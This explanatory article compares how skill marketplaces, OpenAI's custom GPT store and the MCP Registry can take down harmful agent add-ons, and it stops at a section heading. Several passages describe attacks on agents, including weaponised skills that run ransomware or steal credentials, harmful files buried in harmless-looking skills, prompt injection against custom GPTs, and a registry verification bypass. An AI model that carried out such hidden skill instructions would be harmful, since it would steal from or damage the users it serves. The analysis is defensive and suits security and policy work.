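# Agent skill marketplaces and what platform takedown can control

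## Agent skills and the services that list them

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. An agent here is a language model that can read files, run commands and contact websites. The program that runs the agent and loads its skills is called the client. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw are both clients. A skill might tell the agent how one firm lays out its invoices, or how to fill in a PDF form. Skills are separate from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so retraining or patching the model does not change existing skills.

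Users find skills through marketplaces, registries and aggregators. A marketplace is any service where users can find and install skills, whether or not anyone there reviews them. A registry is a catalogue that points to a package or server and need not hold the code, and an aggregator copies listings from elsewhere. Similar services list custom GPTs, which are versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT that a maker has set up with instructions, files and tools, and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent. If an item turns out to be harmful, the service that hosts it can remove the listing, the files or the publisher's account. This is called a takedown, and it is arguably the main way to control skills already in circulation.

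Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025. Within weeks, developers had put thousands of skills on the code-hosting site GitHub and written loaders for rival clients, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). The format became an open standard on 18 December 2025, according to an update notice in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and Anthropic counted 1 million skills published and nearly 280 million installed.

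Anthropic transferred the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, on 22 October 2026, according to its own announcement. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, welcomed the project on the foundation's site the same day. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's release and transfer in one sentence whose only date is December 2025, which could be mistaken for the date of the transfer. The confusion probably comes from Anthropic's earlier donation of MCP to the foundation on 9 December 2025 (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The October 2026 donation covered the standard's name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation. It gave the foundation a say over the format but no power to remove anyone's skill.

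### Inside a skill folder

Every skill folder must contain one file, SKILL.md. A complete one can be very short:

```
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Turns rough meeting notes into a one-page
  summary. Use when the user pastes notes or asks for minutes.
---

# Meeting notes

1. Put the decisions first, one line each.
2. List every task with its owner and due date. If the notes
   give no owner or date, write "not stated".
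3. Follow the layout in template.md.
4. Run scripts/check_dates.py on the summary and correct
   any date it flags.
```

The lines between the dashes are the frontmatter, a block of labelled fields. Two are required, the name and the description. Stuffbucket's *Agent Skills Specification*, a third-party summary of the official rules, says the name can be up to 64 characters long and has to match the folder's name. The description can be up to 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The author writes instructions in ordinary language below the frontmatter. This example also relies on a template and a small Python script in the same folder.

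Agent Skills, the standard's own website, describes three stages of loading. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each available skill. For Claude, these go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede anything the user types. If the user then pastes in some notes and the task matches the skill's description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens template.md or runs the date checker only when it reaches a step that needs it. An agent can therefore keep many skills available while loading little text for each, and it can run a script without reading the code. Anthropic's PDF skill keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, and it includes a script that extracts a document's form fields without adding the script or the document to the text the model is working from.

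This staging makes skills harder to review, because a skill with a harmless description can contain a harmful file two levels down. No stage requires the client to check whether a marketplace still lists the skill.

Skill authors can use an optional field, allowed-tools, to name tools that the agent may use without asking for confirmation. The field isn't a permission system, although it looks like one. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* that in at least one major client, every tool the author leaves out stays available. Of the 6,061 marketplace listings whose frontmatter they could parse, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those understated what the files could do.

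### Why a skill can outlast the model that wrote it

A skill folder isn't tied to a particular model. It contains plain-text instructions and ordinary scripts, which a model update doesn't change. A user who leaves one client can move the folder to another that reads the format. However, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents features that Claude Code adds to the standard, and a skill that relies on them may lose some functionality in other clients.

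Models can write skills as well as use them, and Anthropic advises skill authors to have Claude record its successful approaches in a skill. The most direct test of whether such skills help other models is in *SkillRevise* (2026). *SkillRevise* had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write skills and revise them over several rounds of test feedback, then gave the finished files, unchanged, to four other models. On a set of 57 tasks, all four solved more with GPT-5.5's skills than with none, though the size of the gain varied considerably. Each model did better still with skills revised on its own runs, so part of what a skill contains suits only the model whose runs shaped it. The choice of tasks also makes the result look better, because GPT-5.5 had already solved all 57 using those skills, and skills that had failed for GPT-5.5 were therefore left out.

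Skills can also work for models newer than the one that wrote them. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to build a library of procedures, then ran the library unmodified on six models, including GPT-5-mini and two from the later Qwen3.5 family. No model's success rate fell. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the small Qwen3.5-9B reached 98.5% with the library, slightly above GPT-4o's 96.3%.

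Other results are more mixed. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 comparisons in which one model used another's skill. Of these, 42% showed a gain of more than five percentage points over no skill, and 70% showed no loss. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because skills that the researchers' own pipeline had marked as deprecated were kept as blanks, which can do no harm. The method a model uses to write a skill also matters. In *OpenSkill* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used three methods to produce skills for four weaker models. Skills from two of the methods transferred reasonably well, but those from the third left performance below the no-skill baseline.

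The clearest failures occur when a weak model is given a strong model's skills. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested published skills that already helped a strong model and found that weaker models did worse with them than with no skill in six of eight settings. Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 59% to 67.5% but cut GPT-5.4-mini's from 48% to 39.5%. The researchers attribute the failures to steps that the skill leaves out and the strong model fills in. But when *Work2Skill* (2026) swapped skills between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B on 64 computer-use tasks, each model improved with the other's skills as well as with its own.

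These results probably overstate how well skills work in ordinary use. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that experimenters have nearly always hand-picked the right skill for the task, whereas an agent in ordinary use chooses from whatever its user has installed. The tasks were also benign, so the results don't show how often a newer model would refuse a harmful skill that an older one followed. Even so, a harmful skill won't necessarily stop working when the model that wrote it is retired. A capable newer model can often follow the instructions, and a bundled script that copies a password file will do so whichever model starts it.

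### Who holds the files and who can stop them

Add-ons that look much alike to a user differ a great deal in who could switch them off.

| Kind of add-on | Who holds the files | Where they run | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT | OpenAI | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI; the maker, by deleting it |
| Remote MCP server | The server's operator | The operator's machines | The operator; the client's maker or an administrator, by blocking the connection; the user, by disconnecting |
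| Local MCP server | The user, once installed | The user's machine, often with the user's own access rights | The user or the machine's administrator; the client's maker, if the client has a way to disable it |
| Skill uploaded to a hosted account | The platform | The platform's sandbox, an isolated environment | The platform; the account holder or an organisation's administrator |
| Skill copied to a user's disk | The user | The user's machine, inside the agent's session | The user or the machine's administrator; the client's maker, if the client has a way to disable it |

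OpenAI hosts and runs every custom GPT, so removing one can affect all its users at once. Much the same is true of a skill in a hosted account. When the format launched, Weights & Biases' *Anthropic introduces Agent Skills* described an interface through which developers manage skills on Anthropic's platform, with a sandbox to run the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* reported that administrators of business accounts can also distribute skills to everyone in their organisation from one place. They can presumably withdraw them the same way.

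The platform loses that control when the same folder is on a laptop. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in isolation on Claude's programming interface but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, although Claude Code has since gained optional isolation modes. "Installation is a copy," Pandey and colleagues write. The user places the folder where the agent looks for it, and the skill can then use whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has. If a marketplace deletes its listing, the user's copy remains. The company that supplies the model may still be able to refuse a request or close an account, but those measures act on the user and leave the folder in place.

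Since 24 November 2026, remote MCP servers have been able to supply Claude with skills alongside tools. Anthropic announced this feature, which is in public beta, in *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). The skills update with the server, and users don't have to install them separately. An operator who withdraws a bad skill therefore prevents everyone connected to the server from using it in future. An operator could also use an update to turn a good skill into a bad one after a directory had reviewed it.

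### Malicious skills and prohibited-use skills

Control over the files matters less when everyone wants the skill gone. A malicious skill harms the person who installed it. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025 security researchers ran live ransomware through a weaponised skill. The user approved it once, and it could then read and write files, download code and open network connections with no further prompt. Two months later, a campaign used at least 1,184 skills on a major marketplace to deliver code that stole login credentials. Victims of such a skill will delete their copy if somebody tells them about it, and most would accept a client that deleted it for them.

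A prohibited-use skill helps a willing user do something that a platform's rules or the law forbid, such as sending phishing emails in bulk or stripping the licence check from paid software. It harms someone else, who may never learn that the skill exists. The user has every reason to keep a backup, ignore warnings and switch off automatic updates, and will look for a mirror after a takedown. Some skills belong in both categories, since a fraud tool can also steal from the person using it. Others are hard to classify. For example, whether a skill for testing a network's defences is lawful depends on whose network it tests.

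Research on skill security has concentrated on whether skills are malicious and what they are able to do. Pandey and colleagues assessed the two separately in 6,309 marketplace listings. About one in twenty received a verdict of suspected malicious intent, and seven in ten had at least one powerful capability, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. Neither figure measures how many skills serve a prohibited use. A skill that drafts phishing emails may need no special access and may not harm its installer, so it could look unremarkable on both measures. Evidence that a marketplace is good at catching skills that steal passwords is therefore poor evidence that it catches skills built for prohibited uses.

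### The case for takedown

The argument for relying mainly on takedown starts with how people get skills. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs *The Agent Skills Directory*, where a single command installs a skill for any of many clients, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw. Anthropic's totals imply about 280 installations per published skill, a volume that is hard to explain by people passing folders to one another. If a few services handle much of that traffic, their moderation teams can cut off much of the supply. Anthropic did not break down installations by service, so it is unclear how concentrated they are.

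A takedown also needs no retraining. More than 70 platforms read the same format, so removing a skill protects anyone who later looks for it on that service, whichever client and model they use. Training a model to resist the skill protects only that model's users, and only once the new version ships. Moderators need to find the listing, but they don't need to understand why the model obeyed the instructions.

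Pandey and colleagues cite two crawls of one marketplace that found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. Careful human review of every new skill would be expensive at that rate of growth, whereas takedown deals only with the listings that cause problems. But harm can spread before a takedown. Li and colleagues describe a credential-stealing campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and passed 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, an average of about 55,000 a day. At that rate, a takedown one week sooner could have prevented several hundred thousand installations, though it would not have helped the machines already infected.

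The effect of a takedown depends largely on which service removes the skill. Vercel's install command takes the owner and name of the code repository that holds the skill's files. If Vercel delists the skill, anyone who knows the repository's name can still fetch it until the repository's host removes it too.

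## Custom GPTs, which OpenAI both lists and runs

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023 and opened the GPT Store, its marketplace for them, two months later. It is now about to retire them, and its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date. Workspaces with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027, as do those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. The change affects every ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* gives detailed dates only for Enterprise customers and allows for exceptions on other plans.

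OpenAI stopped people from making new GPTs some months before this deadline. Personal account holders could still share a GPT by public link or put it in the store, according to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. By 18 August, they could no longer create or publish new GPTs, according to a help page that a user quoted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. Most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create GPTs on 26 October. Existing GPTs still run.

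The replacement is a package that OpenAI calls a plugin, which can hold skills, connections to outside apps, or both. It is unrelated to the ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI ended in 2024. The software vendor Alpic reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had merged ChatGPT's app directory, which dated from December 2025, with the plugins it had been building since March for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, makers may be able to move a GPT's published instructions and reference files into a plugin. The instructions presumably become a skill, since skills hold a plugin's instructions. OpenAI warns that people who can use a public GPT may not have access to the plugin that replaces it.

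### From draft to store

The maker of a custom GPT can write instructions, upload files, choose tools and suggest opening prompts. The maker can also add either apps, which users connect to their own accounts, or actions, which send requests to an outside service. OpenAI says that when it retires a model, it switches GPTs to a similar current one, so a custom GPT, like a skill, can outlast the model it started on.

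The maker then decides who can use the GPT. The current version of OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists five levels: invited people only, colleagues with the link, the whole workspace, anyone with the link, and the GPT Store. Strangers can search for a GPT only in the store. When the store opened, OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* stated that a GPT open to anyone with the link would not appear there. Makers who wanted a listing also had to verify a name or a website, which on a personal account can mean supplying billing details or proving ownership of a domain.

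OpenAI announced a review system when it launched the store. *GPTRACKER*, a large study of misuse in the store by Shen, Shen and colleagues, describes the system as a mix of automated checks, human review and user reports. Under the current rules, OpenAI may check a GPT automatically before its maker shares it more widely or publishes it. Some requirements have little to do with harm. For example, a GPT may fail because it uses an app that doesn't support public sharing or because one of its actions lacks a link to a privacy policy.

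A link to a privacy policy does not guarantee proper disclosure. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 GPTs and the 44,102 parameters they use in calls to outside services. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research by Carrillo's group as finding that many GPTs connect to services that collect extensive personal data, and that the GPTs' privacy policies very often fail to disclose this properly.

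If OpenAI blocks publication, the maker can change the GPT and try again, keep it for private use, or appeal where OpenAI offers that option. During an appeal, the maker can still use the GPT but can't edit or share it until OpenAI decides or the maker withdraws the appeal.

### What a removal reaches

OpenAI can block a GPT from the store alone or from all sharing. In *GPT not included in GPT Store*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a maker with more than 30 GPTs reported being unable to publish some of them in the store and unable to share others at all. A GPT barred only from the store can still reach anyone who has its link, provided link sharing stays on. If OpenAI turns off all sharing, the link should stop working for everyone except the maker, including regular users, because they have no copy of their own.

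OpenAI lets makers keep using a GPT privately after it blocks publication, but the same rules don't make clear whether they can do so after it takes down a GPT that is already public. Private use hardly matters for a malicious GPT, because the maker has nobody left to deceive. It matters much more for a prohibited-use GPT, because the maker may want to use it themselves, for example to write phishing emails.

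OpenAI has already shut down a whole class of add-ons in this way. ChatGPT plugins, an earlier means of connecting ChatGPT to outside services, ran on their providers' own servers, so OpenAI couldn't delete their code. But people could use the plugins only through ChatGPT, and all of them stopped working there when OpenAI ended the mechanism on 9 April 2024. The providers kept their servers and could offer the same services elsewhere, including through a custom GPT with an action. The shutdown is good evidence of how far OpenAI's control reached. It doesn't show how well OpenAI could find harmful plugins, because OpenAI was discontinuing the whole product and removed harmless plugins along with any harmful ones.

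The retirement of custom GPTs should have a similar effect. *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) reports that from 11 December, users who open a GPT's link will find an inaccessible page.

### How many GPTs break the rules

Estimates of the share of GPTs that break OpenAI's rules range from about one in 370 to more than half, mostly because researchers counted different things. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 GPTs and gave examples of misuse such as "Slot Machine Scout", which provided gambling services. Shen and colleagues put the number of misused GPTs in that sample at eight, and searched a far larger part of the store for GPTs that advertised a forbidden purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues instead tested what GPTs would answer.

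| Study | GPTs examined | What counted as a violation | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* | 1,000 | A service against OpenAI's policy, on manual review | 0.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 | A forbidden purpose visible in the name, description or opening prompts | 0.27% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782, from three policy areas | At least one answer against policy under test | 58.7% |

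Shen and colleagues searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024. A small version of GPT-4o then scored every GPT's public text against a list of forbidden uses. Two of the researchers reviewed the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a cut-off and kept those both judged to be misused. This left 2,051 GPTs from 1,634 makers. The largest groups concerned illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm, such as gambling (338).

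That count is probably too low. It would miss any GPT with an innocent description, whatever its instructions contained. Even among the fairly high-scoring GPTs in a trial sample, the cut-off missed about one in six of those the researchers had labelled as misused.

To look for hidden purposes, the team checked the web domains shown on all the GPTs with VirusTotal, a service that detects known threats. VirusTotal found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs and labelled most of the domains as phishing or malware. Some of these GPTs posed as new trading platforms to trap users.

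Many of the 2,051 openly misused GPTs instead served willing users. The most popular, with 300,000 interactions, rewrote machine-generated text to evade AI detectors. The store ranked it 18th worldwide in the writing category.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose three areas that OpenAI's policies address explicitly: romantic companionship, cybersecurity and academic work. Their software sent each GPT test prompts tailored to its description, and a language model judged the answers. The model's judgments closely matched human labels, with an F1 score of 0.975 (F1 combines false alarms and missed violations into one figure, where 1 is perfect). The researchers chose areas where violations were likely, so 58.7% is not an estimate for the whole store.

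The pass mark was also strict, since a single bad answer made a GPT non-compliant. A GPT with an independent 10% chance of giving a bad answer to each prompt would fail a ten-prompt test about 65% of the time. The non-compliance figure therefore shows how many GPTs can produce forbidden answers but gives little indication of how often they do.

More important for takedown, a comparison with uncustomised GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed that most violations originated in the underlying model and that the makers' settings tended to amplify them. Removing one of these GPTs does little good if ordinary ChatGPT will give much the same answer, so OpenAI would achieve more by changing the model.

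Removal is more useful against GPTs built for a forbidden purpose. On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs. When they next searched the store, on 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone. This was the largest wave of removals they recorded, and more followed. Their software also visited the address of any GPT missing from the search results to check whether it was inaccessible or had only dropped out of search. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI took a GPT down or its maker made it private, but the timing suggests that OpenAI removed most of these.

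OpenAI was able to remove more than a thousand GPTs within two weeks of receiving a list of them. Its own review had left those GPTs public, many of them probably for months, since the creation of misused GPTs had peaked in November 2023 and January 2024. The researchers reported another 247 on 12 November 2024. At least in that period, finding rule-breaking GPTs seems to have been harder than removing them.

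### Republishing and copying

A maker who loses a GPT can make another, and Shen and colleagues found five who did. One created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" in May 2024, lost it around the end of July and created "Vortex GPT" on 3 August.

Five is a small number among 1,634 makers, but the researchers could match only makers who returned under the same account, and their scoring would have missed a new GPT with an innocent name and description. Republishing also took little effort. Another maker created 97 GPTs in four hours, all for getting past AI detectors. OpenAI's ban on new GPTs has since stopped personal accounts from republishing this way, though their holders can still build plugins.

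Copies of a GPT's text can also exist outside OpenAI's servers. Its maker wrote the instructions and may well have kept them. In a managed workspace, colleagues with permission to view a GPT's settings can also read them. OpenAI hides the instructions of public GPTs from users, but it doesn't fully protect what makers put into a GPT. Rodriguez and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues, who tested more than 200 custom GPTs and found them susceptible to prompt injection, a technique that uses crafted input to override a model's instructions. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies had shown that hostile prompts can make GPTs leak the contents of their reference files, then looks for other ways the files can leak.

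Most misused GPTs depend mainly on their instructions. GPTracker ran 1,314 of them and found that about 80% worked without using any tools. Someone who has those instructions can paste them into another company's model or a SKILL.md file, and a takedown by OpenAI won't affect the copy. The copy may work less well, because the other model may respond differently or refuse.

GPTs that rely on outside services are harder to move, and some of them are more harmful. Among GPTs built for illegal activity, those that called an outside service answered inappropriate questions at a rate 22.81% higher, on average, than those that used no tools. OpenAI doesn't audit or control how these services use or store the data they receive. When OpenAI removes such a GPT, it cuts ChatGPT's connection to the service, but the service keeps running on somebody else's machines.

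The coming retirement gives honest makers a reason to copy their GPTs too. *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems* (Komando, 2026) offers a one-minute method for saving a GPT or a Gem, Google's equivalent, and a prompt for rebuilding it. Anyone who keeps the saved text has a copy that OpenAI can't remove.

OpenAI's new plugins are easier to copy than custom GPTs were. According to OpenAI, an administrator can upload one as a ZIP file, or import a whole marketplace from GitHub and update it daily. A plugin can also include MCP apps that run on the user's computer. OpenAI gives some plugins a "Verified" badge after reviewing them for quality, reliability and usefulness, but warns organisations that the badge doesn't replace their own security review.

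Workspace administrators can disable a plugin for their members. If they disable only one of its apps, the plugin can stay installed, and any skills that don't need the app may continue to work.

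## Anthropic's directory and plugin marketplaces

OpenAI runs every custom GPT itself, but Anthropic has much less control over the skills people use with Claude. Anthropic keeps a directory of skills, plugins and connectors (its name for MCP servers), but people can also add plugins from a Git repository or upload their own folder. Anthropic warns that its directory review doesn't cover either of these.

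| Route | Who chooses the contents | What Anthropic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's directory | Developers submit; Anthropic accepts or refuses | Every plugin version, by automated scan; every new plugin listing, by a person |
| Official Claude Code marketplace | Anthropic | Anthropic selects the plugins |
| Someone else's marketplace | The owner of the repository | Nothing |
| An organisation's private library or marketplace | The organisation's administrators, and members if allowed | Uploads, by malware scan, on Enterprise plans only |
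| A folder the user adds by hand | The user | Uploads to an Enterprise account, by malware scan; nothing if the folder stays on disk |

Claude Code adds the official marketplace the first time someone starts an interactive terminal session. According to Anthropic, users have to add any other marketplace themselves, including a community marketplace that the company also runs. Creating a marketplace takes little more than a catalogue file in a Git repository. Claude Code reserves the official marketplaces' exact names, so Anthropic can stop an impostor from registering as "claude-plugins-official", but Anthropic doesn't approve the contents of third-party marketplaces.

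Kapner (2026) wrote in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that the marketplace for Claude Code plugins has no central vetting and no code signing. The point about vetting is fair for marketplaces that other people run, but too broad for Anthropic's directory.

The reviewed part of the market is small. Anthropic's *Add new capabilities to Claude* lists 539 plugins, while the company counted a million published skills in October 2026. Even if every plugin held ten skills, the catalogue would contain about half a percent of that total. Its most popular plugins still reach many people. An earlier version of Anthropic's plugin page showed just over a million installations for a web-design plugin.

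### What the directory's rules forbid

Anthropic's Software Directory Policy bars software that breaks the company's Usage Policy or helps someone else break it. The ban therefore covers prohibited-use skills as well as malicious ones. The policy also bars software that helps users get around Claude's safety guardrails or that extracts data from Claude's memory, chat history or users' files.

Some rules are specific to instructions that a model will read. A skill's description has to match what the skill does, and the skill can't contain hidden or encoded instructions. It also can't tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. Without that ban, a developer could get a harmless skill approved and later change its behaviour by editing a web page.

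Unless it gives written permission, Anthropic also excludes some lawful software, namely software for moving money or cryptocurrency, showing advertisements, and most AI generation of images, video and audio.

The policy provides for initial and ongoing reviews, and developers may have to fix problems to stay listed. However, the Software Directory Terms don't oblige Anthropic to monitor software after listing it. The terms let Anthropic remove software from some or all of its directories at any time and for any reason, such as user complaints or security concerns.

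Developers must have a way to receive vulnerability reports from Anthropic and outsiders, and must investigate them with reasonable care. The policy requires them to deal with problems "within reasonable timeframes" but doesn't set a number of days. Neither document requires a developer to warn people who have already installed a flawed version.

### How a plugin gets listed

A developer submits a plugin from a GitHub repository, and Anthropic scans the newest version. That version can pass, fail or go to a human reviewer. If it fails the security scan, the developer may see the type of problem, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. Developers can appeal each refusal or rejection once.

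A person reviews every new listing before it goes live. By default, an Anthropic reviewer also publishes each later version, but Anthropic can let a trusted plugin's updates go live automatically once they pass the security scan. If an update fails, the directory keeps offering the last published version. After a failed security scan, no further updates go live until a reviewer clears the plugin.

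An organisation can create at most ten submissions in any 24 hours. That limit would slow the kind of bulk publishing seen in OpenAI's store.

### Community and Verified labels

Connectors in the directory are labeled either Community or Verified. Anthropic automatically scans each new connector for compliance with its policy and lists it as Community by default. If a connector seems highly useful, Anthropic may then select it for Verified review, in which staff run a functional test of each tool. Because selection depends on usefulness, a risky connector that few people want may never get this review.

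An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* said that the company had reviewed Verified connectors for "quality and security". Anthropic now makes the narrower claim that it tested the tools for quality and compatibility and found that the connector met the directory policy at the time. It adds that verification isn't a security audit. The directory also doesn't require developers to prove they own a connector's web domain, according to Anthropic, although the MCP Registry does.

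Even a thorough test of a connector could go out of date quickly, because connectors run on their developers' servers, where developers can add or change tools without resubmitting the connector. Anthropic does rescan every new version of a plugin.

### Who gets scanning for malicious code

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun checking Claude's add-ons for malicious code in August, but only on its Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms that the upload scanner is available only on Enterprise plans. It gives no start date, but says scanning is on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

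Novaknown's claim is too broad because Anthropic scans plugins in its directory before publishing them, and customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can also install them.

On Enterprise plans, the scanner checks a third-party skill or plugin when someone uploads or edits it, usually within two minutes. A skill that passes installs normally, and one that gets a warning stays usable but shows a caution banner. If a skill fails, Claude blocks it unless an administrator or someone else with the right permission allows that version.

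The scanner's coverage has large gaps. It skips skills that were in the organisation before scanning began, that users create with Claude, or that arrive through an MCP server. It doesn't run for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use settings for US health-privacy law. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that the scanner doesn't check skills that developers upload through the API.

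The scanner also looks only for skills that misuse their access, for example by quietly sending data elsewhere. It isn't designed to catch skills written for prohibited uses, though Claude could still refuse to follow them.

Anthropic tells users to install skills only from sources they trust. For skills from less trusted sources, *Use skills in Claude* advises reading the bundled files, with particular attention to scripts, code dependencies and instructions to contact outside networks. Anthropic's enterprise guide also recommends running the scripts in a sandbox to check that they do what the skill describes.

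Novaknown objects that this is work for a security team, which a ten-person firm is unlikely to have. Administrators also can't read the files in skills that employees upload for themselves; they see only the names and sharing status. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* explains that they can, however, require approval before a skill enters the organisation's library, and that the reviewer sees every file. This control is useful because it doesn't depend on the scanner, but on Team plans the usual default is to publish without review.

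### Skills in an account and files on disk

When a user uploads a skill to a Claude account, Anthropic stores it and makes it available in chat. Claude Code also copies enabled skills from the account at the start of a session and checks for changes about every ten minutes. It doesn't do this if the user signs in with an API key or runs Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock.

When a user installs a plugin from the Claude Code command line or copies a skill folder into place, the files stay on that machine and don't appear in the account. Deleting a skill from the account therefore doesn't remove these local copies, even if they are identical to the deleted skill.

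Users can easily make their own copy of a directory skill, and the copy doesn't depend on the listing. They can't edit the listed version, but Anthropic's *Browse skills, connectors, and plugins in one directory* tells anyone who wants changes to download the skill, modify it and upload the result.

### When Anthropic drops an item

Delisting stops people from finding and installing a plugin through the directory, though the change can take time to reach every Claude app. Anthropic describes the effect on existing users only for delistings that the developer requests. In those cases, users stop getting updates, and their copy "may be removed". Anthropic doesn't say when it will remove a copy, or promise to remove copies when it takes a plugin down itself.

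Losing updates protects users who still have an older, harmless version of a plugin that has since turned malicious. But if an honest developer's plugin has a security flaw, its users may be unable to get the fix from the directory.

Connectors are harder to withdraw because the developer's server keeps running. When a developer changes the address behind a directory listing, existing connections to the old address keep working, and Claude shows them as custom connectors. Custom and directory connectors use the same infrastructure, so users could probably reconnect to a delisted server by entering its address. Anthropic would have to block connections to the server to prevent that.

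### When an administrator withdraws a skill

An organisation's administrators have more direct control over skills in its library. According to Anthropic, if an administrator selects "Remove from library", Claude permanently deletes the skill and all its versions for everyone, and people who had it turned on lose it immediately. A copy that Claude Code has synced from the account should disappear at the next check.

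Turning off publishing is much weaker. It stops members from adding skills to the library, but already published skills stay there until an administrator removes them. Administrators can separately stop members from creating or uploading their own skills, which should keep them from putting a withdrawn skill back into an account.

None of this deletes a file that an employee has downloaded. Claude Code users can also add the organisation's library as a marketplace and install plugins from it onto their machines. If they later sign out or join another organisation, the library appears empty but the installed plugins keep loading, so a former employee could still have a working copy.

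### One skill by two routes

Suppose a developer writes a skill that turns bank statements into spreadsheets and packages it as a plugin. The first version works as described, but the second includes a script that sends each statement to the developer's server.

If the developer uses Anthropic's directory, Anthropic can refuse the plugin at the first scan or when a person reviews it. It can also refuse the second version when the developer submits it. If the scan catches the script, users keep the version without it, and Anthropic holds later updates until a person reviews them. If the scan misses the script, Anthropic can still delist the plugin after a complaint. Delisting stops new installations from the directory and may remove existing copies.

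The developer could instead publish the plugin through a public repository and post the installation command on a forum. Anyone who runs that command gets files that Anthropic hasn't reviewed. Claude Code doesn't automatically update plugins from such marketplaces unless the user turns on automatic updates, so existing users may not get the second version for a while, but new users would get it immediately.

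Anthropic has no listing to remove in this case. It could ask GitHub to take down the repository, change Claude Code to block the plugin, or rely on Claude to notice and refuse the harmful step. If someone added the plugin through their Claude account, Anthropic could presumably also delete the copy stored there.

Anthropic requires a plugin's GitHub repository to be public before the plugin's directory listing goes live. Delisting the plugin would leave that repository in place, as with Vercel's directory, and anyone can create a marketplace whose catalogue points to the repository.

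## The MCP Registry and the services that copy it

The official registry for MCP servers, like a Claude Code marketplace, is a catalogue that points to files kept elsewhere. Model Context Protocol (2025), the open-source project behind the standard, launched it as a preview on 8 September 2025. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. At the end of November 2026 the registry was still in preview, with no guarantee that it would stay online or keep its data.

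Each entry gives a server's name, version and description, where to find it, and how to start it. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a weather server's entry points to a package on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. Other entries point to PyPI for Python, NuGet for .NET, or a container registry such as Docker Hub, which stores software as ready-to-run images. A remote server's code stays on the operator's machines, so its entry gives a web address and doesn't need a package.

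The registry's maintainers can change what people find, but they can't delete a package from npm or switch off a remote server. They expect aggregators to copy the entries and add ratings or security checks, and clients to read the aggregators' catalogues rather than the registry itself.

### Proving who publishes a server

Before publishing, a developer must prove control of a namespace, the first part of the server's name. Someone who signs in with the GitHub account "alice" can publish under io.github.alice. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name, so that ordinary members can't overwrite its servers. A company can use its web domain instead. It puts a public cryptographic key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and the registry checks that the publisher holds the matching private key.

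The registry also checks that the package belongs with the entry. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, an npm package must contain the server's registry name, PyPI and NuGet packages must include it in their README files, and container images must include it in a label. These checks should stop people from listing packages they can't edit.

*CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in the MCP Registry's check on container images. If the container registry refused the MCP Registry's request because it had received too many requests, the MCP Registry accepted the image without checking its label. Version 1.7.9 of the MCP Registry's software fixed the flaw.

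Verifying a publisher's identity does little to show that a server is safe. An impostor can't publish under another company's domain, but could still put that company's name in the second half of a server name, after their own GitHub username. Publishers also can't edit the details of a published version, so they have to publish a new version to change them. But operators can still change a remote server's code, as they can with the connectors in Anthropic's directory.

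### What the maintainers remove

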